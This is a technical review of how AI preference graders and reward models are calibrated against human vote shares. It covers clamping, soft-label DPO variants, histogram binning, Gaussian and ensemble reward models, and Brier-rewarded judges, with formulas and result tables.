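Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This helped larger models identify the better response but made the labels extreme. The model usually named a winner in its written reasoning, so it then gave that option a probability close to 1.

A little probability theory explains the effect. Let $z$ stand for a possible piece of reasoning. The model's overall probability of choosing A is

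$$P(A) = \sum_z P(z) \, P(A \mid z).$$

Suppose 70 percent of the possible pieces of reasoning favour A and 30 percent favour B. The overall probability of A is about 0.7, but any single piece gives a label near 1 or near 0. Averaging over many pieces would recover the 0.7 but take more computation. The researchers averaged five pieces per question when testing accuracy, which helped slightly. For the training labels they used clamping, which takes less computation. It lowers any probability above an upper limit to that limit and raises any probability below a lower limit to that limit.

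Clamping the soft labels to between 20 and 80 percent slightly improved the chatbot's behaviour, and clamping them to between 40 and 60 percent improved it further. Without clamping, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. The main results use the 40 to 60 percent limits.

Clamping makes extreme labels less extreme but doesn't restore calibration, because it sets all labels beyond a limit to the same value and so erases the differences among them. Temperature scaling also softens labels but keeps their order, as the next table shows.

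| Original label | Clamped to 40–60% | Temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 53% |
| 62% | 60% | 56% |
| 97% | 60% | 85% |

If 62 and 97 percent were the true vote shares, clamping would leave the labels 2 and 37 points too low. Labels clamped to the upper limit could be calibrated on average only if people happened to split about 60 to 40 across those pairs.

For labels that start near 0 or 1, clamping is much like label smoothing. In the example where 70 percent of the reasoning favours A, the clamped label is 0.6 in 70 percent of cases and 0.4 in the rest. These labels average 0.54, so a student trained on many such pairs would forecast 54 percent. Without clamping, the labels would have averaged about 0.7, the teacher's own overall probability, so clamping moves the student's forecast away from the teacher's.

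Clamping may have helped anyway because the chatbot's training uses scores, not probabilities. A label of 97 percent corresponds to a score gap of 3.48, and a label of 60 percent to a gap of only 0.41. With smaller gaps, the chatbot gains less reward from making a harmless response increasingly emphatic. Clamping also probably reduced the influence of harmlessness relative to helpfulness, since the researchers clamped only the labels from the feedback model.

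### What the calibration plot tested

Bai and colleagues plotted the feedback model's calibration on 217 new comparisons that they had written themselves, and called its probabilities "reasonably well-calibrated". Most of the comparisons were subtle tests of harmlessness, and each had one response designated as better. In some, that response was both harmless and helpful, while the other was evasive.

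The set extended an earlier one from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), for which researchers had written about fifty comparisons each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. *FinGPT* (2023), which adapted the earlier set into Finnish, remarks that both choices in each example "can be considered correct". Neither set included votes from a panel, so the outcome in the calibration plot was the researchers' own judgment. That judgment may be sensible, but it doesn't show how the public would split.

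The plot is also imprecise. Sorting 217 comparisons into ten equal bins would leave about 22 in each, so an observed frequency near one half would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The plot shows only the teacher's calibration, and the preference model trained on the teacher's labels could have been better or worse calibrated.

In another test, the researchers asked language models to tell harmful conversations from ethical ones. They kept only the 254 conversations that a crowdworker and an independent reviewer both placed at the same end of a five-point scale. This is a reasonable way to find clear cases, but it removes the conversations on which people disagreed.

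### Training a language model directly on soft labels

Some developers skip the preference model. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, they train a language model on the comparisons themselves, using a score that comes from its own probabilities. An answer's score rises as the model becomes more likely to write it than the starting model was. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the starting model, the score gap between answers A and B is

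$$h = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(A) \, \pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A) \, \pi(B)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant set by the developer. Ordinary DPO uses hard labels and the penalty $-\ln \sigma(h)$. A variant called conservative DPO, or cDPO, uses soft labels with the cross-entropy penalty, so its best gap again gives a forecast equal to the label.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different penalty. It replaces the winning answer's probability with $\pi(A)^p \, \pi(B)^{1-p}$, where $p$ is the soft label for A, and the losing answer's probability with the same expression with A and B swapped. This is a weighted geometric average of the two probabilities. After the same replacement in the starting model, the penalty simplifies to

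$$L = -\ln \sigma\big((2p - 1)\,h\big).$$

The factor $2p - 1$ is 1 for a label of 100 percent, 0.4 for 70 percent and 0 for 50 percent. The resulting method, GDPO, therefore ignores evenly split pairs and learns slowly from close ones. The next table gives the strength of the push towards A for a 70 percent label, leaving out the constant $\beta$ that multiplies every entry. DPO treats the label as 100 percent.

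| Current forecast for A | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.12 |

cDPO stops pushing once the forecast reaches 70 percent and pushes back if it goes higher. GDPO starts with the same strength as cDPO but keeps pushing at every finite gap, because its penalty always falls as the gap grows. In GDPO, then, the soft label controls how much a pair counts and is not a target for the forecast. A model trained this way could end up forecasting 95 percent for an answer that its labels put at 70.

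Under GDPO, one soft label is also no longer equivalent to many votes. Ten separate votes that split 7 to 3 each have a label of 1 for the chosen answer, so GDPO is the same as ordinary DPO on them and the best forecast is 70 percent. If the developer combines the votes into a single label of 0.7, the best gap is infinite.

The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, on soft labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. Most labels in existing datasets were 95 percent or more, so the researchers created pairs of answers with labels closer to 50 percent. They then measured how often each trained model's answer beat one written by PaLM 2-L.

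| Task | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for everyday activities | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Same task, trained without the most confident labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Helpful conversation | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless conversation | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |

cDPO did worse than hard labels on four of the five tasks, even though it was the best of the three at predicting which answer the teacher would prefer. On the planning task, DPO's accuracy at this fell from 94 percent on familiar kinds of pairs to 62 percent on pairs that included answers by GPT-4, and cDPO held up better on average. The researchers blame a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing. When a language model always produces its most probable text, an accurate fit to the training data can lead it to a common but mediocre answer. They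 reproduced this in a simulation with 100 possible actions, where the cDPO model matched the data closely and gave its highest probability to an action with a low reward.

If this is right, the best way to use soft labels depends on the goal. A developer who wants calibrated forecasts should keep the cross-entropy penalty, while one who only wants better text might prefer GDPO. However, almost all the evidence for better text comes from the teacher, PaLM 2-L, which both supplied the labels and judged the results. A trained model could therefore win by learning the teacher's preferences. The researchers leave human votes to future work.

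On a question that splits people 60 to 40, GDPO would keep moving the chatbot towards the majority's answer, but more slowly than DPO would.

### Recalibrating reward models with histogram binning

A developer with an overconfident teacher can correct its probabilities before using them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with two public reward models in *How Humans Help LLMs*, which studies how companies can check the work of human annotators. They needed estimates of how likely people were to prefer each answer.

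Their method, histogram binning, replaces each forecast with an observed frequency:

1. Take half of the comparisons in a dataset and compute the reward model's forecast for each.
2. Sort the forecasts into 30 bins with equal numbers of comparisons.
3. In each bin, find the fraction of comparisons in which the first answer won.
4. Whenever a new forecast falls in that bin, use this fraction instead.

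They applied it to the Beaver reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,000 comparisons, and to a Skywork reward model on a Skywork dataset of 77,000. Each bin had roughly 1,300 comparisons or more, enough to estimate a frequency with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. On the other half of each dataset, the corrected probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than the original ones were. The corrected probabilities were mostly near one half on PKU-SafeRLHF and mostly far from it on the Skywork data.

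The order of the answers matters in this procedure. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) warns that if a tester always computes the probability that the recorded winner beats the loser, only a grader that is always right and completely certain can have zero calibration error. Binning would then turn every forecast into 1. The paper also found that adding more wrong labels to the training data lowered calibration error on a benchmark. Wrong labels shrink score gaps much as label smoothing does, so a lower calibration error doesn't prove that a grader has learned which pairs are close.

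Histogram binning doesn't separate close pairs from clear ones within a bin either. For example, a tenth of the comparisons in a bin might be moral questions on which 60 percent of people prefer the first answer, while 96 percent prefer it on the rest. Every pair in the bin would then get a corrected forecast of about 92 percent, which is 32 points too high for the moral questions. Separate bins for moral questions would help if the dataset contained enough such questions.

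Liu, Wang and colleagues checked the corrected probabilities against one recorded label per comparison, not against vote shares. If the reward models' training data included these same datasets, it covered both halves, and the correction might work less well on unfamiliar answers. The researchers then used the corrected probabilities to represent the population's preferences, which assumes that the teacher model accurately reflects what people prefer.

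### Calibrated graders in feedback loops

A grader's errors can build up when another system keeps adapting to its verdicts. Liu (2026) tested whether graded feedback reduces this buildup in *Calibrating the Evaluator*. A language model chose among 11 strategies for answering, each with a weight that set how often it was used. In every round, a second language model compared an answer written with the chosen strategy to one written with a fixed strategy.

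In the standard loop, a win multiplied the strategy's weight by 1.08 and a loss multiplied it by 0.96. In the calibrated loop, the grader output a probability $c$ that the answer was better. The program adjusted it using ten recent judgements, and the weight changed by $0.08(2c - 1)$. A probability of 50 percent therefore left the weight unchanged. About 31 percent of the grader's probabilities lay between 40 and 60 percent, and the standard loop would have counted each of these as a full win or loss.

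Liu measured how much training on one type of task (text or image descriptions) distorted the weights the system later learned on the other. The calibrated loop produced 20 percent less distortion than the standard loop in one direction and 49 percent less in the other. A second measure of the difference between the weights fell by 45 and 67 percent. When the standard loop used equal step sizes for wins and losses, the calibrated loop's advantage on the first measure shrank to 14 and 21 percent.

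This is weak evidence for calibration. The experiment had only five runs per condition, and the paper is inconsistent about which models it used and whether the main reduction was 20 to 49 percent or 23 to 31 percent. The two loops also changed weights by different rules. If all 11 strategies started with equal weights, a win in the standard loop would add about 0.007 to a strategy's weight, while a fully confident verdict in the calibrated loop would add 0.08. A fairer test would have included a loop that used the grader's stated probabilities without adjusting them. The experiment used no human votes, so it can't show whether the feedback came closer to what people prefer.

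Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran a more careful test at the company FuturixAI, but on mathematics. Their grader estimated the probability that a solution was correct. They averaged its estimates over both orders of the options and corrected them with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions. Training a small language model with the corrected estimates as rewards raised its accuracy on a standard set of problems from 72.2 to 76.8 percent. Training with the answer key gave 76.9 percent, and random rewards gave almost no improvement.

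They also checked calibration on the solutions that the model wrote during training, which most studies of graders don't do. The grader's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the same underlying language model used as an ordinary judge. On the problems that the small model mostly failed, the grader gave an average probability of 28 percent when only 17 percent of the solutions were correct. A correction fitted to one set of answers can fail on harder ones, and the researchers could detect this because they had the answer key for the mathematics problems.

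### What laboratories have published since

Developers now use AI labels widely, but publish little about whether the probabilities behind them match human votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used 16 language models to label comparisons, with largely the same guidelines as its human annotators. The instructions included a note on how controversial each question was. This note could help a developer find divided questions, but it doesn't record how many people preferred each answer.

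Published calibration figures mostly come from questions with an agreed answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces reward models that predict a distribution over quality ratings. On RewardBench, an ordinary language model had an expected calibration error of 26.7 percent, compared with 10.6 and 5.2 percent for two versions of the new model. The correct labels came from checks by GPT-4o and people, not from votes.

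Agnihotri and Kapoor also reviewed how some leading Chinese laboratories train their models. DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers using written scoring guides. Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers, and Kimi K3 uses a judge that ranks answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. None of the three reports states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, though the Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

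## Training graders to predict how opinion splits

A preference model trained on majority verdicts is likely to be overconfident on questions that divide people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in standard reward models, which favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Researchers have tried four main ways of training graders to predict how opinion splits. Each improved some measure of fit, but none of the experiments had a large panel of people compare answers to moral or political questions.

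### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues measured how often raters disagreed in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and marked their preference as slight or significant, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave each answer a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred each rater's preference from the difference between her two scores. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. Raters diverged on 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

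These figures probably overstate how often the public is divided. If 90 percent of people preferred the same answer on every pair, a panel of four would still disagree about 34 percent of the time. A stricter count includes only pairs on which some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. That leaves 11 percent of MultiPref and 15 percent of HelpSteer2.

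To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well with each other. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
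| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

The first four causes concern style. They make up half of the causes assigned in MultiPref and two thirds of those in HelpSteer2. For instance, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, raters disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word answer was better.

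No category specifically covers moral or political disagreement. The last four come closest, and include disagreements over whether a chatbot should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government. They make up 28 percent of the causes in MultiPref, which includes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but only 5 percent in HelpSteer2. A grader that predicts disagreement well on HelpSteer2 may therefore have mostly learned to predict when people differ over length and layout.

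### Confident graders on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, using either the majority's label or every rater's label. On MultiPref pairs where no rater opposed the majority, the model trained on majority labels gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of 79 percent of being preferred. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the average was still 66 percent. Training on every rater's label lowered these averages to 67 and 58 percent. Skywork, a much larger public reward model, averaged 84 and 76 percent on the same two groups.

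The models were about as decisive on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even when trained on every rater's label. Training on every label seems to have lowered confidence on all pairs, much as label smoothing does, instead of only where raters disagreed.

The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify the contested pairs. They used a measure called AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. The reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

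The result that training on individual votes recovers the vote shares assumes unlimited data, so this doesn't contradict it. With about 10,000 pairs and four votes on each, the models didn't learn which pairs were contested. Results below 0.5 may occur because answers that people strongly disagree about also tend to differ most in length and format, which strongly affect reward models' scores. The test may also be somewhat unfair. If the agreed pairs include unanimous ties, even a perfect forecaster of vote shares would have trouble telling those ties from contested pairs, because it would predict 50 percent for both a tie and an even split.

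Language models prompted as judges had the same problem. One judge, which could declare a winner or a tie, named a winner on 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs where raters diverged, 73 percent of those where they agreed on a winner, and 43 percent of those where they agreed on a tie. When raters diverged over an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent.

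An early remedy came from Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*. They had a language model vote ten times on each training pair and turned the votes into a margin $m$, which is 1 if all ten votes agree and 0 if they split evenly. The training penalty became

$$-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m),$$

which asks for a larger score gap on pairs where the simulated votes agree. They tested the model on 106 pairs whose prompts had several valid answers, and the correlation between its forecasts and estimated vote shares rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 pairs with a single correct answer it stayed at 0.80. The estimates came from three annotators who guessed how ten people would vote.

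The margin does not reduce confidence on contested pairs, though, because when the votes split evenly, $m$ is zero and the penalty is the ordinary one. When 90 percent of people prefer an answer and $m$ is 0.8, the forecast that minimises the expected penalty is 95 percent. The method therefore predicts vote shares somewhat less accurately but separates easy pairs from hard ones more clearly.

### Predicting a spread of scores

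A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. A Gaussian reward model predicts two numbers for each answer, a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, as if different people's scores for the answer followed a bell curve. If people's scores for the two answers are independent, the share who prefer A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

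where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A gap of 0.5 between the means gives 96 percent if both spreads are 0.2, but only 60 percent if both are 1.4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a model of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues later changed how it learns. They assumed that a rater calls a tie if her scores for the two answers differ by less than 0.5, marks a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more. The model could then learn from the full distribution of raters' labels, including ties. They also assumed that the two scores are positively correlated when many raters call a tie, because people who like one answer tend to like a similar one.

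The new model chose the preferred answer about as often as a Bradley-Terry model and was better at finding contested pairs, with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. The older Gaussian model reached 0.549 and 0.573 and was much less accurate. A third model, trained to predict how raters would distribute scores from 1 to 5, did best on HelpSteer2 with 0.648. An answer counted as divisive if this model predicted both scores of 1 and scores of 5. These are improvements, but a grader with an AUROC of 0.615 ranks a contested pair above an agreed one about 62 percent of the time, so it misses many divided questions.

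Even so, such a model can help find them. Zhang and colleagues used the third model to rank the prompts of WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 that it predicted to be most divisive. In 21 of them, one answer complied and another refused, and the benchmark's own judge preferred the complying answer each time. In 8, the request was ambiguous.

In Zhang and colleagues' training, the bell-curve model can't give two answers' scores a negative correlation, which fits political disagreement poorly. Suppose answer A argues for legal abortion and B argues against it. People who give A a high score will tend to give B a low one, so the scores are negatively correlated. If A's scores average 1 and B's average 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, treating them as independent implies that 76 percent of people prefer A. If the scores are perfectly opposed, the correct figure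 is 69 percent.

### Why comparisons can't determine the spread

If we double every mean and every spread in a Gaussian model, its forecasts stay the same. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone therefore can't determine the means and spreads. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the forecasts unchanged, but this is harmless and is also true of Bradley-Terry scores.

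Each prompt could even have its own unknown scale, because raters compare answers only to the same prompt. If a model gives answers about abortion a spread of 3 and answers about geography a spread of 1, people don't necessarily disagree more about abortion. When a prompt has only two answers, comparisons also can't show which has the larger spread, because the spreads enter the formula only through $s_A^2 + s_B^2$. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs partly solve the scale problem, since doubling the scores would change how many ties the model predicts.

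Fang and colleagues fix the scale by having each answer judged on its own against two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, which we can think of as "acceptable" and "excellent". Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that the answer passes the lower and the higher threshold, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on the standard bell curve with those fractions below them. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

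Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84 percent of people find an answer at least acceptable and 16 percent find it excellent, then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ about −1, so the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If the figures for a second answer are 69 and 31 percent, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. More people call the second answer excellent and more call it unacceptable, as we would expect of a divisive answer.

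In the experiments, however, the threshold labels came from models rather than people. The researchers scored each answer with a public reward model or a DeepSeek language model as the judge, and set the thresholds so that the labels marked low, middle and high scores. Each answer gets one pair of labels, while the theory requires the proportion of people who would place it above each threshold. The labels can fix a scale, but the spread a grader learns from them is closer to uncertainty about the judge's score than to disagreement among people.

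Fang and colleagues trained several models on datasets with split votes and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench, which uses answers marked as correct, and PPE-P, which uses human preferences. The table gives the Brier scores of the models built on Llama-3.2-3B. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 percent would score 0.25. The threshold labels in the last row came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

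| Model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.194 | 0.295 | 0.178 | 0.285 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 0.209 | 0.236 | 0.169 | 0.267 |
| Gaussian | 0.201 | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.264 |
| Gaussian with two thresholds | 0.167 | 0.239 | 0.141 | 0.246 |

The thresholds helped most on RewardBench, where each pair has an agreed answer and labels from a strong judge add information about quality. The gains were smaller on human preferences. After training on MultiPref, the ordinary model with soft labels did slightly better than the one with thresholds. After training on HelpSteer3, the model with thresholds scored just below 0.25, the score a constant forecast would get, and the other three models did worse than the constant forecast.

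In the MultiPref columns, majority labels scored better than soft labels on questions with a marked answer but much worse on human preferences. The choice of test can therefore reverse the conclusion about which labels are better.

### Rewarding judges for honest probabilities

A language model used as a judge can write its probability down as a number, which developers can reward directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, did this with reinforcement learning. The judge reads two answers, may reason about them, and states a probability $p$ that the second is better. The program compares $p$ with one vote $y$, which is 1 if the voter preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise, and gives the reward

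$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2.$$

This reward is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. A judge that gives no usable probability gets zero. Because the Brier score is proper, the judge's average reward is highest when it states the true vote share. For a share of 60 percent, stating 0.6 gets 0.76 on average, stating 0.5 gets 0.75 and stating 1 gets 0.60. The reward strongly discourages false certainty but only weakly discourages small errors, so a judge needs many votes to learn the difference between 50 and 60 percent.

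In this method, the judge forecasts the split for each pair of answers separately and doesn't score individual answers, so it can predict majorities that form a cycle or shares that no set of Bradley-Terry scores could reproduce.

Li and colleagues compared four ways of using a budget of 50,000 votes. Two used reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each, one with the Brier reward and the other with a log reward. The other two used ordinary training on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and the judge learned to write the observed share either directly or after reasoning. The next table compares the main versions with two untrained methods, both based on the probabilities the model assigns to the symbols "A" and "B". The squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted share and the share in a panel of ten votes.

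| Method | Gemma-2-9B, squared error | Gemma-2-9B, ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B, squared error | Qwen-2.5-7B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Same, temperature scaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Trained on shares of ten votes | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Log reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |
| Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

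The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error on both models, but much of the improvement is available without training. Dividing the scores by a single temperature achieved about four fifths of the reduction from 0.116 to 0.076 on Gemma, with a slightly lower ECE, and about two thirds of the reduction on Qwen. A squared error of 0.076 is still large. It corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, and the small size of the panels explains only part of that.

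The ECE figures may not measure calibration against votes. If the researchers had computed their Brier scores from the same votes as the shares, every method's Brier score would exceed its squared error by the same amount. On Gemma the difference ranges from 0.018 to 0.039. This suggests that they used the majority's verdict as the outcome, which would give the ECE figures the fault that Baan and colleagues described. Temperature scaling's small advantage on Gemma would then be little evidence of which judge better predicts a random person's choice.

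Training had a clearer advantage in reducing order effects, which a single temperature can't remove. Qwen's stated probabilities favored the same answer in both orders only 50 percent of the time before training, but 90 percent of the time after training with the Brier reward. Swapping the answers still changed its forecast by about 10 percentage points on average, which is as large as the difference between a 60 to 40 split and an even one, so averaging the forecasts from both orders is still worthwhile.

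The researchers conclude that a budget is better spent on many prompts with one vote each than on fewer prompts with ten. Their result agrees with what Tao and colleagues found when fitting a temperature, but the researchers changed the training method as well as the data. Running reinforcement learning on the 5,000 prompts with ten votes each would have separated the two effects.

A more serious limitation is that the votes came from a language model rather than people. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each pair while playing a randomly chosen persona, and treated ten such verdicts as a sample of a population. The trained judges therefore learned how Gemini's verdicts vary with the persona, which may differ from how people's verdicts vary. The one test on human data used 1,000 comparisons, each labelled by three people. The Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73 percent of the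 time, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4. This shows that the judge can pick the option most people prefer, but the test didn't measure whether it can predict the size of the majority.

### Several reward models that vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give up on one grader that represents everyone. They train several reward models and give each one a weight. Every model votes for the answer it scores higher, and the forecast for A is the total weight of the models that prefer A:

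$$\hat{p}(A, B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)].$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight of model $j$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between this forecast and the vote share is at most $\varepsilon$. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, because the forecast must be close to the vote share on each pair, not just on average.

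Such an ensemble can represent opinions that a single score cannot. In the earlier example about abortion, 60 percent of people preferred A to B, 60 percent preferred A to C and 90 percent preferred B to C, but the best Bradley-Terry fit wrongly predicted that most people would prefer B to A. An ensemble of three models reproduces all three shares exactly. The first model ranks the answers A, B, C and has a weight of 0.5, the second ranks them A, C, B with a weight of 0.1, and the third ranks them B, C, A with a weight of 0.4.

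Halpern and colleagues prove four results about these ensembles:

1. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for a single prompt with a limited number of answers and known vote shares. No algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.
2. A small ensemble can come close. Pick $k$ people at random and build one reward model that matches each person's preferences. On average the squared error is at most $1/(4k)$, as in any poll of $k$ people, so some ensemble of 25 models has an error of at most 0.01.
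3. Developers can remove models with extreme preferences without losing too much calibration.
4. With enough comparisons, an ensemble that fits the training data well will also fit new pairs of the same kind.

The third result guarantees little on divided questions. A model counts as extreme if it disagrees with the public more than $\beta$ times as often as the best possible model does, where $\beta$ is at least 2, and the result guarantees that extreme models have at most $1/(\beta - 1)$ of the weight. If every question splits people 70 to 30, the best model disagrees with a random person 30 percent of the time, and a model that always sides with the minority disagrees 70 percent of the time. Even that model disagrees only about 2.3 times as often as the best one, and at that value of $\beta$ the bound is about three quarters of the weight.

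The researchers build an ensemble by training one model at a time. They train the first on soft labels and each later one on the ensemble's remaining errors. After every step, a program readjusts the models' weights. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A and the first model votes for A. The ensemble then forecasts 100 percent, 30 points too high, so training pushes the next model towards B. If that model votes for B, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the correct forecast.

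The models in an ensemble don't correspond to actual groups of people, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same vote shares and the method searches for any mixture that fits. The researchers found that the models ranked answers to value-laden prompts quite differently. This shows that the models aren't copies of one another, but it doesn't show that anyone holds the views they represent.

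### Is the single-model baseline fair?

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, in which reward models supplied the votes. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than the best possible single model, and the gains levelled off at around six models. But Halpern and colleagues assumed the single model could only output 0 or 1. When opinion splits 60 to 40, the best such model outputs 1 for the majority's answer and has a squared error of 0.16. An ordinary reward model converts the gap between two answers' scores into a probability, so it could predict 0.6 and have no error.

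Even a constant forecast of 0.5 can beat this baseline. If the majority's share on a pair is $m$, the baseline's error is $(1 - m)^2$ and the constant's error is $(m - 0.5)^2$. The difference is

$$(1 - m)^2 - (m - 0.5)^2 = 0.75 - m,$$

so the constant forecast wins whenever the average majority is below 75 percent. The table applies this formula to the average majorities that the researchers report, assuming that the test pairs resemble the rest of each dataset.

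| Dataset | Average majority | Advantage of always forecasting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 84% | −0.09 |

Two models that always disagree, each with half the weight, produce this constant forecast. An ensemble of two could therefore beat the baseline by a wide margin on MultiPref without any information about which pairs are close. Beating the baseline on the Reddit summaries is better evidence, because a constant forecast would fail there.

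The baseline makes more sense for the researchers' purpose. They want to train a separate chatbot on each reward model, and a chatbot trained hard on one model's scores will nearly always give the higher-scoring answer, even if the score gap implies only a 60 percent preference for it. A mixture of such chatbots could give that answer to 60 percent of users and the other answer to the rest. The experiments don't include the obvious comparison for forecasting vote shares, which is a single model trained on the same soft labels, with its score gaps turned into probabilities.

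### Predicting the beliefs behind the votes

Both the trained judges and the voting ensembles aim to match the overall vote share. Li and colleagues, the team behind the example of the Van Gogh painting and not the one that trained the judges, also want a model to say which beliefs produce that share. The share alone can't distinguish two confident camps from one undecided public, and they work out what is lost by ignoring the difference. If $Y$ is a random person's choice and $B$ is her belief, a forecast for the whole population has an average log score that is worse by

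$$I(Y; B),$$

the mutual information between the two, than forecasts that take each person's belief into account. Take the earlier example of two equal camps, where 90 percent of one and 30 percent of the other choose A. Forecasting 60 percent for everyone costs 0.673 on average, while forecasting each camp's own share costs 0.468, so pooling loses 0.205. For a public in which everyone is torn in the same way, it loses nothing.

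Demographic labels recover only some of this. If $G$ is a label such as a person's party, and it affects her choice only through her belief, then

$$I(Y; B) = I(Y; G) + I(Y; B \mid G).$$

The first term is what we learn from the label, and the second is the disagreement that remains among people with the same label. In the example above, if party matches a person's camp 80 percent of the time, knowing her party recovers about 0.07 of the 0.205. The researchers estimate that in US survey data, party gives only 0.035 bits of information about an answer on average. With two equally large parties and two options, that would be a split of about 61 to 39 in one party and the reverse in the other.

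Their method, belief-grouped policy optimisation, trains a language model as follows:

1. The model reads a question and writes a list of up to four beliefs. For each belief it gives a one-sentence description, the share of people who hold it, and the percentage of those holders who carry each label.
2. For each belief, it predicts how the people who hold it would choose.
3. The training program takes real votes and uses Bayes' rule to estimate which belief each vote came from.
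4. It rewards each prediction with a log score, weighted by those estimates, and rewards the whole list for predicting votes and labels, with a small deduction for every belief.

In the example with two camps, a vote for A is split 75 to 25 between the first camp and the second, because $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. A vote for B is split 12.5 to 87.5. Each camp's prediction is therefore trained mostly on votes its members were likely to cast. To find rare beliefs, the model also writes some lists during training after seeing four votes. The program keeps what it learns from these lists only if they predict other votes well. After training, the model sees only the question and averages the camps' predictions, weighted by their shares.

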